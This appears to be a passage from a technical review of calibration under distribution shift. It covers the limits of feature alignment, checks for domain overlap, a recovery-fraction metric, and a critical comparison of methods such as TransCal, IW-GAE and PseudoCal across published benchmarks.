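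Now let the feature map add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are uniform between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can do better than chance. But every feature value has opposite labels in the two domains. For example, 0.8 means label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target. Any classifier that uses these features is therefore right in exactly one domain at each value, so its source and target error rates add up to 1. A classifier that is always right on the source, with 100% confidence, is perfectly calibrated there but has a target ECE of 1. Importance weighting can't reduce this ECE because all the weights equal 1.

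Covariate shift holds for the inputs in this example but not for the features. Johansson and colleagues explain the difference by writing out the label probabilities given the features:

$$q(y \mid z) = \frac{\int_{\phi(x)=z} p(y \mid x)\, q(x)\, dx}{\int_{\phi(x)=z} q(x)\, dx}.$$

This is an average of the label probabilities of all inputs with features $z$, weighted by how often each input occurs in the target. The source has the same formula with $p(x)$ in place of $q(x)$. The two averages can differ if $\phi$ maps inputs with different label probabilities to the same $z$; otherwise they agree.

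The training objective can't detect this. In another example, from Johansson and colleagues, inputs are points in a square and the label is 1 in the upper half. The source occupies the upper left and lower right quarters, and the target occupies the other two. A feature map that keeps only the vertical coordinate allows a perfect classifier in both domains. One that keeps only the horizontal coordinate aligns the domains just as well. Predicting label 1 on the left is then perfect on the source but wrong on every target input. Both solutions bring the objective to zero, its lowest possible value. The first feature map works in both domains, so assuming that such a map exists isn't enough to find it.

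### When the class frequencies differ

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every feature map. Let $\varepsilon_p$ and $\varepsilon_q$ be the source and target error rates of a two-class model, and let $d_{JS}$ be the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. If the class frequencies differ at least as much as the features do, then

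$$\varepsilon_p + \varepsilon_q \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Bigl( d_{JS}\bigl(p(y), q(y)\bigr) - d_{JS}\bigl(p(Z), q(Z)\bigr) \Bigr)^2.$$

Better alignment shrinks the second distance, which raises the lower limit on the combined error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that algorithms of this kind are fundamentally flawed when the class frequencies differ.

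The bound is rather weak. If class 1 makes up 50% of the source and 80% of the target, and the features match perfectly, it guarantees only that the two error rates add up to at least 3.7%. A simple count raises that minimum to 30%. With identical features, the classifier predicts class 1 equally often in both domains, so its predicted shares must be off by at least 30 percentage points in total, and the error rates must add up to at least that much. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't always the tightest. In their example, where both classes are equally common in both domains, the bound is zero even though the error rates add up to 1.

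The same count gives a lower bound on calibration error in the target. Suppose the model is right on 95% of the source and well calibrated there. Its confidence depends only on the features, so its average confidence on the target is also 95%. Its error on the target is at least 25%, so its accuracy there is at most 75% and its ECE is at least 0.20. Weights based on the features are all 1, so they leave this calibration error unchanged.

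Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect by adversarially training networks on four shifts between the digit data sets MNIST, USPS and SVHN, which have different class frequencies. Target accuracy rose quickly for about the first ten iterations, then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. Stopping at the peak would help, but finding it requires target labels. Park and colleagues stop early when the domain classifier becomes too confident, but they designed this rule to stabilise training, not to detect too much alignment.

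### Early results

Park and colleagues tested weighting and alignment, separately and together, on digits and on Office-31, which has photographs of office objects from Amazon, a webcam and a digital SLR camera (DSLR). The table shows the target ECE in percent. The ± figures are standard deviations over ten runs on the same data, so they reflect only randomness in training. The standard deviations for the source temperature were 0.01 or less.

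| Shift | No scaling | Source temperature | Weighting | Aligned features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS to MNIST | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 ± 1.8 | 17.1 ± 1.0 | 10.6 ± 4.7 |
| MNIST to USPS | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 ± 1.4 | 11.5 ± 1.4 | 10.9 ± 1.5 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 33.9 | 28.6 | 26.1 ± 0.5 | 23.4 ± 0.4 | 21.6 ± 5.4 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 ± 9.0 | 3.9 ± 2.0 | 8.6 ± 5.6 |
| Amazon to webcam | 43.8 | 26.7 | 21.8 ± 1.2 | 17.3 ± 2.3 | 13.5 ± 1.6 |
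| DSLR to Amazon | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 ± 0.0 | 21.4 ± 3.2 | 21.3 ± 2.8 |
| Webcam to Amazon | 27.5 | 54.6 | 54.2 ± 0.0 | 25.2 ± 1.4 | 19.9 ± 6.5 |

Averaged over the seven shifts, the ECE is 33.6% with the source temperature, 31.0% with weighting alone, 17.1% with aligned features and 15.2% with both. Most of the improvement comes from alignment, although Park and colleagues also consider the effect of weighting substantial. Weighting helped most on the shift from USPS to MNIST, where it did better alone than the full method did. They think this shift is small and the target is more varied than the source.

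In the shift from MNIST to SVHN, importance weighting made calibration worse with and without feature alignment, and the results varied widely between runs. Park and colleagues attribute this to unstable weights, which they think come from imperfect optimisation of the domain classifier and the aligned features. The result depends on very few examples, as it did with the single hard input in a sample of 100.

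On the two shifts to Amazon, weighting alone changed almost nothing, and the results hardly varied between runs. A likely reason is that Park and colleagues' bound adds one half to every weight. If the domain classifier recognises every source image as source, the estimated weights are all close to zero, so the weights in the loss are all close to one half and the fit returns the source temperature.

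The source temperature made the classifier much more overconfident. From DSLR to Amazon, it was right on only 30% of the target images, but its average confidence rose from 65% before scaling to 96% after. Park and colleagues also report how much of the ECE comes from overconfidence, which shows that the full method made the classifier underconfident. Overconfident bins contributed 4.1 points of the full method's ECE and underconfident bins 17.2, so its average confidence was only about 17%. This is a large improvement for a user who mainly fears false confidence, but the confidences are still far from correct.

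The experiments used small networks, and the classifiers misclassified 23% to 70% of the target examples. The results don't include an oracle temperature, so we can't tell how much of the remaining calibration error a better temperature could have removed.

### Checking overlap without target labels

Before trusting a weighted temperature, one can test for poor overlap, most simply by measuring a domain classifier's accuracy on held-out inputs. With equally many inputs from each domain, the best possible accuracy is $(1 + V)/2$, where $V$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two domains' probabilities for the same set of inputs. An accuracy near 100% means the domains barely overlap in the features the classifier uses, which may include irrelevant ones such as the black border.

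A less extreme domain classifier accuracy is hard to interpret. In the easy/hard example, it is 90% if the source has no hard inputs and 89.5% if 1% of its inputs are hard, yet enough labels would solve only the second case. Accuracy can also look reassuring when the source lacks part of the target. If 10% of the target is new and the rest matches the source, the best domain classifier is right only 55% of the time.

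A high effective sample size doesn't prove good overlap either. In the samples of 100, it is highest when the sample contains no hard examples. One therefore also has to check the average weight before any rescaling.

A more direct check is to estimate the share of target inputs that have no similar source input. Johansson and colleagues define a measure of this kind, the support sufficiency divergence. They call an input poorly covered if its source density is below a threshold $\epsilon$ and no higher than its target density. The divergence is the share of poorly covered inputs in the target minus their share in the source. In the easy/hard example, it is 0.8 when the source has no hard inputs. When 1% of source inputs are hard, it is 0.79 with a threshold of 0.05 but 0 with a threshold of 0.005. The threshold should therefore depend on how many labelled examples are available.

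Ordinary distances between distributions don't measure how much of the target the source covers. In one of Johansson and colleagues' examples, a common kernel-based distance is smaller for a pair of domains with a serious lack of overlap than for a pair in which the source covers the whole target. Their own measure of the lack of overlap is 0.33 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

Densities are hard to estimate for images, but distances between features can serve the same purpose. One can measure the distance from each held-out source input to the nearest other source input, and use the 99th percentile of these distances as a cutoff. Without a shift, about 1% of target inputs would be farther than the cutoff from their nearest source input, so the check is to count how many actually are.

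If $m$ is the share of the target that is not covered and $A$ is the estimated accuracy on the covered part, accuracy on the whole target lies between $(1-m)A$ and $(1-m)A + m$. For $A = 90\%$ and $m = 5\%$, the range is 85.5% to 90.5%, which may be good enough. For $m = 80\%$, it is 18% to 98%. The range still assumes covariate shift in the covered part, and none of these checks can test that assumption.

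The results of all the checks also depend on which features are used. Zhao and colleagues' example passes them all after alignment: the domain classifier performs at chance, the effective sample size equals the actual one, and every target input has close neighbours in the source. It makes sense to run the checks on the original features too. If they fail there but pass after alignment, the recalibration relies on the assumption that alignment removed only irrelevant differences. Labels for a small sample of the poorly covered inputs would test that assumption.

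### Questions that never resolve

Sometimes nobody can obtain such labels. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for yes/no questions and has a long record on ones that have since resolved, such as whether a central bank would raise interest rates by June. A temperature fitted on this record makes the forecaster well calibrated. A historian then asks the forecaster whether more than 10,000 people died in a particular ancient battle. The question has a true answer, but no one will ever learn it because no reliable count survives.

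Here the source is resolved questions and the target is questions that can never be resolved, so by definition the two don't overlap. A domain classifier might separate them by subject or wording, and aligning their features might make them look the same. Neither would show whether the forecaster is right on 80% of the historian's questions that it answers with 80% confidence. It could be right on 55% or 95% of them, and its record on resolved questions and the unlabelled questions would be the same. Johansson and colleagues make the general point that if two hypotheses both fit the source data, the target inputs and the assumptions, but predict different target labels, the data can't determine those labels.

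In the earlier examples, someone who pays for labels can compute the oracle temperature. For the historian's questions, no one can compute an oracle temperature, a target ECE or a recovery fraction, so no one can measure whether a recalibration has succeeded. Archaeologists occasionally find evidence that settles a question everyone had considered unanswerable, and the forecaster's record on such questions would be worth having. But the forecaster may be better at those questions than at the ones that stay open.

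## How much calibration the methods have recovered in tests

Benchmarks include target labels, which researchers hide from a method until it has produced its temperature. They then compare the target ECE at that temperature with the ECE at the oracle temperature. The scores depend heavily on who ran the test. TransCal did well in the paper that proposed it, but on one benchmark it did worse than no scaling at all in two later papers.

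### The recovery fraction

An ECE of 10% is a good result if the source temperature leaves 25%, and a bad one if it leaves 8%. The recovery fraction takes this starting point into account, along with the error that even the oracle temperature leaves:

$$R = \frac{\text{ECE}_{\text{source}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{method}}}{\text{ECE}_{\text{source}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{oracle}}}.$$

A method gets 0% if it does only as well as the source temperature, 100% if it matches the oracle, and a negative value if it does worse than the source temperature. In the easy/hard example, the ECE is 18 points at the source temperature and zero at the oracle's. Park and colleagues' extra half leaves 6 points, so it recovers 67%.

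The recovery fraction is unstable when the source temperature is already close to the oracle temperature. In one of Pampari and Ermon's tests, from real-world photographs to product pictures, the ECE was 2.7% at the source temperature, 2.6% at the temperature fitted with target labels and 3.8% with weighting. The recovery fraction is therefore −1,100%, although weighting raised the ECE by only 1.1 points. The fraction can also exceed 100%, because the oracle temperature minimises NLL, not ECE. It is therefore better to average the ECEs over many shifts and compute one fraction from the averages. The papers report only ECEs, so all the fractions given for them are calculated from their tables.

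The share of the gap recovered also depends on the starting point. On Office-Home with CDAN, TransCal recovers 21% of the gap between the source temperature and the oracle. It recovers 57% of the gap between no scaling and the oracle, but ordinary temperature scaling achieves most of that improvement.

The fraction of calibration recovered is easiest to interpret for methods that don't change the predicted classes. Platt scaling can change them, and so can Dong and colleagues' expectation consistency loss, which retrains the network. With either method, part of any change in ECE may come from a change in accuracy.

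### TransCal in its own tests

Wang and colleagues tested TransCal on networks adapted by CDAN, MDD and MCD. The table gives the ECE on the target domain, in percent. The Office-Home rows are averages over all twelve shifts. In VisDA, the shift is from computer-generated images to photographs, in 12 classes. The product reviews come from Amazon and cover books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. CPCS is Park and colleagues' method.

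| Test | Source temperature | CPCS | TransCal | Oracle | Recovered by CPCS | Recovered by TransCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, CDAN | 18.1 | 21.1 | 15.6 | 6.2 | −26% | 21% |
| Office-Home, MDD | 18.3 | 19.0 | 13.7 | 6.0 | −6% | 37% |
| Office-Home, MCD | 21.2 | 21.5 | 13.2 | 5.7 | −2% | 51% |
| ImageNet to sketches, MDD | 14.7 | 14.2 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 5% | 66% |
| ImageNet to sketches, MCD | 13.0 | 12.9 | 10.2 | 3.6 | 1% | 30% |
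| VisDA, MDD | 29.1 | 30.4 | 16.1 | 7.4 | −6% | 60% |
| VisDA, MCD | 23.2 | 22.9 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 1% | 72% |
| Product reviews | 9.2 | not tested | 5.9 | 2.2 | | 47% |

TransCal beats the source temperature in every row, while CPCS makes almost no difference or worsens calibration. The paper's main text makes the results look better for two of the networks. Its averages for CDAN imply a recovery fraction of 31%, but they include the misplaced figures. For MDD, it shows only the six shifts that start from art or clip art, where TransCal recovers 52%. TransCal recovers 25% on the other six, which are in the appendix.

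On the product reviews, about 70% of TransCal's total improvement over the source temperature came from four of the twelve shifts, those from electronics or kitchen appliances to books or DVDs. On these four, the source temperature was worse than no scaling. Its average ECE was 16.5%, and TransCal reduced this to 9.6%. TransCal did worse than the source temperature only on the shift from books to DVDs. That shift is presumably mild, since the source temperature already had an ECE of only 5.9% there.

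The share recovered looks larger in NLL than in ECE. On the six Office-Home shifts in the main text, TransCal closes about half of the ECE gap for both MDD and MCD, but 77% of the NLL gap for MDD and 68% for MCD. This is expected because, near its minimum, NLL grows with the square of the error in the inverse temperature, while ECE grows roughly in proportion to the error. Halving the error therefore removes about half of the excess ECE but three quarters of the excess NLL, so recovery fractions in the two measures shouldn't be compared with each other.

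### Weighting with estimated density ratios

With known weights on CIFAR-10, Pampari and Ermon's weighted temperature closed at least 97% of the gap on the two large shifts. On real shifts, they had to estimate the weights with a domain classifier. They used CDAN networks for Office-Home and for the digit data sets MNIST and USPS, and networks without domain adaptation for Office-31. The table gives the average ECE in percent.

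| Test | No scaling | Fitted on source | Weighted | Fitted on target labels | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, temperature | 10.3 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 3.6 | −3% |
| Office-Home, Platt | 10.3 | 13.4 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 65% |
| Office-31, temperature | 8.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 27% |
| Office-31, Platt | 8.7 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 81% |
| Digits, temperature | 25.8 | 17.5 | 11.9 | 9.1 | 67% |
| Digits, Platt | 25.8 | 19.6 | 10.5 | 2.9 | 55% |

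On Office-Home, importance weighting improved temperature scaling on six of the twelve shifts and made it worse on the other six, with no gain on average. It improved Platt scaling on eleven shifts and made no difference on the twelfth.

Platt scaling had more room to improve, because without weights it was worse than no scaling on both object data sets. The worst case was the shift from product pictures to art, where unweighted Platt scaling raised the ECE from 9.8% to 30.6% and weighting lowered it to 8.5%. That shift accounts for 40% of the total improvement on Office-Home. With 65 classes, Platt scaling has over 4,000 parameters, so it can fit the source much more closely than a temperature can, and its calibration probably worsens more when the domain changes. Even so, weighted Platt scaling had a slightly lower average ECE than any of the temperatures fitted without target labels.

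On Office-31, the gain from weighting the temperature also comes from a single shift. On the shift from webcam to Amazon, weighting reduced the ECE from 13.6% to 3.9%, but it would have been 4.5% without scaling, so weighting mainly removed the error that the source temperature had added. On the other five shifts, weighting raised the average ECE from 5.6% to 6.3%.

Pampari and Ermon give two possible reasons for the poor results. When one domain has far more images than the other, as Amazon does on Office-31, the domain classifier may overfit and produce bad weights. The sets used to fit the temperature may also be too small. The contrast with CIFAR-10 suggests the weights are the main problem, although that test was easier in other ways, with only two classes and thousands of images.

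Joo and Klabjan include a temperature fitted by weighted NLL among their baselines, and it did no better. It recovered 5% on Office-Home, −20% on DomainNet and 1% on VisDA. Two teams have now found that the simplest form of importance-weighted temperature scaling gains almost nothing on Office-Home when the weights come from a domain classifier, although it works almost perfectly with ideal weights.

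### IW-GAE against its predecessors

Joo and Klabjan's main tests used MDD networks on Office-Home and CDAN networks on the other two data sets. The table gives the average ECE in percent, with the recovery fraction in brackets.

| Method | Office-Home | DomainNet | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source temperature | 24.0 | 9.2 | 22.4 |
| Weighted temperature | 23.3 (5%) | 10.5 (−20%) | 22.2 (1%) |
| CPCS | 19.8 (27%) | 9.6 (−6%) | 22.4 (0%) |
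| TransCal | 20.8 (20%) | 25.4 (−261%) | 18.8 (21%) |
| IW-GAE | 8.9 (97%) | 6.3 (47%) | 14.7 (46%) |
| Oracle temperature | 8.4 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

Joo and Klabjan claim that their method, IW-GAE, improves on the best earlier methods by 22% on average. This matches the average of its relative reductions in ECE against the next best method in five settings: 53% on Office-Home with MDD, 31% on DomainNet, 21% on VisDA, 5% on Office-Home with MCD, and 2% on Office-Home with CDAN. IW-GAE was the best method in all five settings, but Office-Home with MDD contributes nearly half of the average.

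IW-GAE can beat the oracle temperature because it sets a separate confidence for each group, so it can correct overconfidence in one group and underconfidence in another. Its ECE was lower than the oracle's on four of the six Office-Home shifts in the main text. From art to product pictures, for instance, it was 4.7% against the oracle's 10.7%. But IW-GAE can also do worse than the source temperature, as it did from art to real-world photographs, where its ECE was 12.9% against 10.6%.

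The way Joo and Klabjan define ECE may favour their method. They sort inputs into bins by the network's original confidence, even when they score IW-GAE. An overconfident network puts many inputs in the top bin, so several of IW-GAE's ten groups can fall in that bin, where one group's overconfidence can cancel another's underconfidence. Bins based on the confidences that IW-GAE reports would separate these groups.

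A method called PTS, which uses no target inputs, had an average ECE of 21.9% on Office-Home, about one percentage point above TransCal's. Information about the target gave TransCal little advantage here, although it should help in principle.

The CPCS row also needs careful interpretation. Joo and Klabjan describe this baseline as minimising a weighted Brier score, with weights from a logistic regression, the kind of estimator they also use for the weighted temperature. If so, the two rows would differ mainly in the loss, yet they are 3.5 points apart on Office-Home.

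### PseudoCal and the failure on DomainNet

Hu and colleagues tested PseudoCal, which needs no source data, on networks trained with six adaptation methods. The table shows the ECE, in percent, averaged over the six methods. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks.

| Data set | No scaling | Source temperature | CPCS | TransCal | Ensemble | PseudoCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
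| Office-Home | 17.0 | 9.5 | 17.1 | 10.3 | 13.2 | 5.2 |
| Office-31 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 15.4 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| VisDA | 16.2 | 12.7 | 13.8 | 7.2 | 14.0 | 4.5 |
| DomainNet | 12.6 | 9.2 | 8.8 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 2.8 |

For networks adapted by three of these methods (ATDOC, BNM and MCC), PseudoCal's recovery fraction is 57% on Office-Home, 68% on Office-31, 80% on VisDA and 75% on DomainNet. TransCal's recovery fractions for the same networks are −7%, 24%, 29% and −74%, in the same order.

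PseudoCal was much less successful at calibrating models that label every pixel of a street scene, when the models were trained on computer-generated scenes and not adapted. Averaged over two training sets, its ECE was 10.9%, compared with 11.9% for the source temperature and 2.5% for the oracle, a recovery fraction of 11%. On one of the two training sets, it did worse than the source temperature.

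These results contradict the earlier ranking in several places. Wang and colleagues found TransCal better than the source temperature on Office-Home, whereas Hu and colleagues found it slightly worse on average. CPCS did worse than TransCal in every row of Wang and colleagues' results, but better on Office-Home and DomainNet in Joo and Klabjan's tests. On VisDA, TransCal improved on the source temperature in all three papers.

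The sharpest contradiction concerns DomainNet. Wang and colleagues report that TransCal had a much lower ECE than its competitors on some DomainNet shifts. Both later papers found it worse than no scaling on average. Hu and colleagues' results for the six adaptation methods suggest why:

| ECE in %, DomainNet | No scaling | Source temperature | TransCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATDOC | 8.2 | 7.5 | 23.5 |
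| MCD | 8.4 | 7.2 | 23.2 |
| MCC | 8.7 | 8.2 | 22.0 |
| CDAN | 10.0 | 7.8 | 20.6 |
| SAFN | 16.0 | 9.0 | 11.2 |
| BNM | 24.3 | 15.6 | 5.9 |

The worse a network's calibration without scaling, the lower its ECE with TransCal. In every row, the two ECEs add up to between 27 and 32. We would see this pattern if the networks were overconfident and TransCal lowered their average confidence by about 30 points each time, however much correction they needed. That would leave a badly overconfident network close to calibrated but make a mildly overconfident one severely underconfident. This explanation is an inference from the totals, because ECE doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident.

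The same explanation would explain much of the disagreement between the papers. The networks in Wang and colleagues' Office-Home tests had average ECEs of 23% to 29% without scaling, so a large correction helped them. Joo and Klabjan's DomainNet networks had an average ECE of 10%, and TransCal raised it to 25%. Two teams found the same failure, so an error in one team's code is unlikely, but both may have used the same released code.

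The failure also appeared when Hu and colleagues tested a vision transformer on the shift from clip art to sketches. ECE was 10.6% with the source temperature and 1.3% with the oracle. It was 23.4% with TransCal, 5.5% with CPCS and 3.6% with PseudoCal. CPCS recovers 55% of the gap between the source temperature and the oracle, and TransCal −137%, the reverse of their order in the TransCal paper.

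### Why the same test gives different scores

The networks differ even when the papers describe them in the same way. Three teams adapted a ResNet-50 with CDAN and measured its average ECE on the twelve Office-Home shifts without any scaling. Wang and colleagues got 27.9%, Hu and colleagues 14.6%, and Pampari and Ermon 10.3%. The differences must therefore come from how the teams trained the networks, split the data or measured the ECE. For example, Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of the labelled source data, and Pampari and Ermon on 70%. The results also vary after scaling with the source temperature. The three teams got average ECEs of 18.1%, 7.9% and 9.6%, in the same order, and Salvador and colleagues report 13.9% for the same benchmark and adaptation method.

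The differences between networks are larger than most of the differences between recalibration methods, but repeated runs don't always show this. Pampari and Ermon repeated each test five times with new starting values for the domain classifier and the calibrator, but kept the data and the classifier being recalibrated fixed. Their averages therefore don't show how the result would change with another network.

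Measured ECE is noisy on small target sets. The art domain of Office-Home has 2,427 images. On a set that size, a perfectly calibrated model with predictions spread evenly over 15 bins would still have a measured ECE of about 2.5% on average. An oracle ECE of two or three percent may therefore be mostly noise, and a one-point difference between two methods on a single shift means little. The amount of noise also depends on the number of bins, but Wang and colleagues used 15, as did Joo and Klabjan.

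PseudoCal also had a tuning advantage over TransCal. Its mixing ratio was chosen partly using target labels from the same collection of benchmarks, whereas TransCal has no such setting to choose by hand. The best ratio was similar across the benchmarks that Hu and colleagues compared, so the advantage may be small for photographs.

Finally, the new method ranks first in each paper. Developers know how to make their own method work and have less reason to do the same for its rivals. Each paper is therefore better evidence that its method can work than that it beats the others. Neither Joo and Klabjan nor Hu and colleagues had proposed TransCal or CPCS, so their results for these baselines are less prone to this bias. But those results aren't neutral either, because a weak baseline makes the new method look better.

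### Language models

The leave-one-task-out tests of Thermometer, by Shen and colleagues, allow a similar calculation for language models. A single temperature fitted on the other tasks replaces the source temperature, and a temperature fitted on the held-out task's labels replaces the oracle.

| Model and tasks | Recovered by Thermometer |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MMLU | 72% |
| FLAN-T5-XL, MMLU | 43% |
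| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, BIG-bench | −7% |
| FLAN-T5-XL, BIG-bench | 55% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MRQA | 14% |

The range is about as wide as for images, and a high value for one model doesn't guarantee a high value for another on the same tasks.

Most tests of newer language models don't include a temperature fitted on source data for comparison. BASC, which uses agreement between a model's own answers, closes 88% of the gap between no scaling and a similar method that uses labels. That figure can't be compared with the recovery fractions of importance weighting, because ordinary temperature scaling on another labelled task might have closed much of the same gap.

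### An independent study of natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues did not propose a method of their own. They set out to find which existing techniques keep image classifiers calibrated under realistic shifts, because most earlier studies had relied on artificial corruptions such as blur. They chose eight tasks:

| Data set | Images | What changes | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | Photographs | Subpopulations within each class | 17 |
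| Entity30 | Photographs | Subpopulations within each class | 30 |
| CameLyon | Tissue samples | Staining | 2 |
| CXR | Chest X-rays | Scanner, patients, class frequencies | 2 |
| RETINA | Photographs of the retina | Equipment, patients, class frequencies | 5 |
| EMBED | Mammograms | Scanner | 4 |
| iCam | Camera-trap photographs | Location, class frequencies | 182 |
| DomainNet | Photographs and other styles | Image type, class frequencies | 345 |

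Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models. Some had one of six network designs and started from random weights. Others started from foundation models such as CLIP and DINOv2, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data. Besides the usual cross-entropy loss, the researchers tried label smoothing, which replaces the labels' 0s and 1s with less extreme values; a penalty on confident predictions; the two together; and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies well.

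They then compared ten ways of recalibrating the trained models. The simple ones include temperature scaling and isotonic regression. Two others are designed for shifted data. Energy-based calibration (EBS) computes a separate temperature for each input from its logits, and density-aware calibration (DAC) adjusts the temperature according to how far an input's features lie from those of known examples. EBS had achieved the best published results on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, especially when combined with DAC.

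EBS has an advantage apart from its formula because it also learns from a small set of images unrelated to the task, in this case photographs of textures. To make the comparison fair, Roschewitz and colleagues also gave the texture images to the simple methods and tested a version of EBS without those images. They found that methods designed for shifts do not necessarily do much better than simpler ones. For single models, the most effective strategy was to add a few unrelated images to the calibration data, whichever recalibration method they used.

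The texture images probably work by lowering confidence. A photograph of tree bark shows none of the classes in a chest X-ray task, so a confident prediction on it can't be right, and fitting the temperature on such images should raise it. Salvador and colleagues' pooled pixelated images also lower the model's confidence without any information about the target. This effect would explain why better calibration under a shift often came with worse calibration on the source.

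Models fine-tuned from foundation models were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both source and shifted data. Without recalibration, combining label smoothing with the penalty on confident predictions gave the best probabilities, but models that were recalibrated afterwards did not need special training. Ensembles improved calibration in both domains, and worked best when each member was recalibrated without the texture images before averaging.

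The advice about ensembles is relevant to Hu and colleagues' comparison, in which ensembles did worse than the source temperature on three of the four data sets. They describe their ensemble as an average of the models' predictions and do not mention recalibrating its members. Doing so might have changed the ranking.

The study covers only a few of the methods developed for a known target. It includes plain temperature scaling and isotonic regression, but not density-ratio weighting, TransCal, IW-GAE or PseudoCal. Roschewitz and colleagues mention Yu and colleagues' multi-domain temperature scaling, but say it is highly impractical to require several domains that capture the later shift. Their negative finding therefore concerns EBS and DAC, which don't use unlabelled target inputs. The study doesn't show whether weighting helps on these tasks.

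The benchmark provides two baselines that the weighting papers lack: a temperature fitted with a few unrelated images and a fine-tuned foundation model. Its code is public, so other researchers could add weighted temperatures. Half of the tasks change the class frequencies along with the images, so this would also test how well the weights work when the covariate shift assumption holds only approximately at best.
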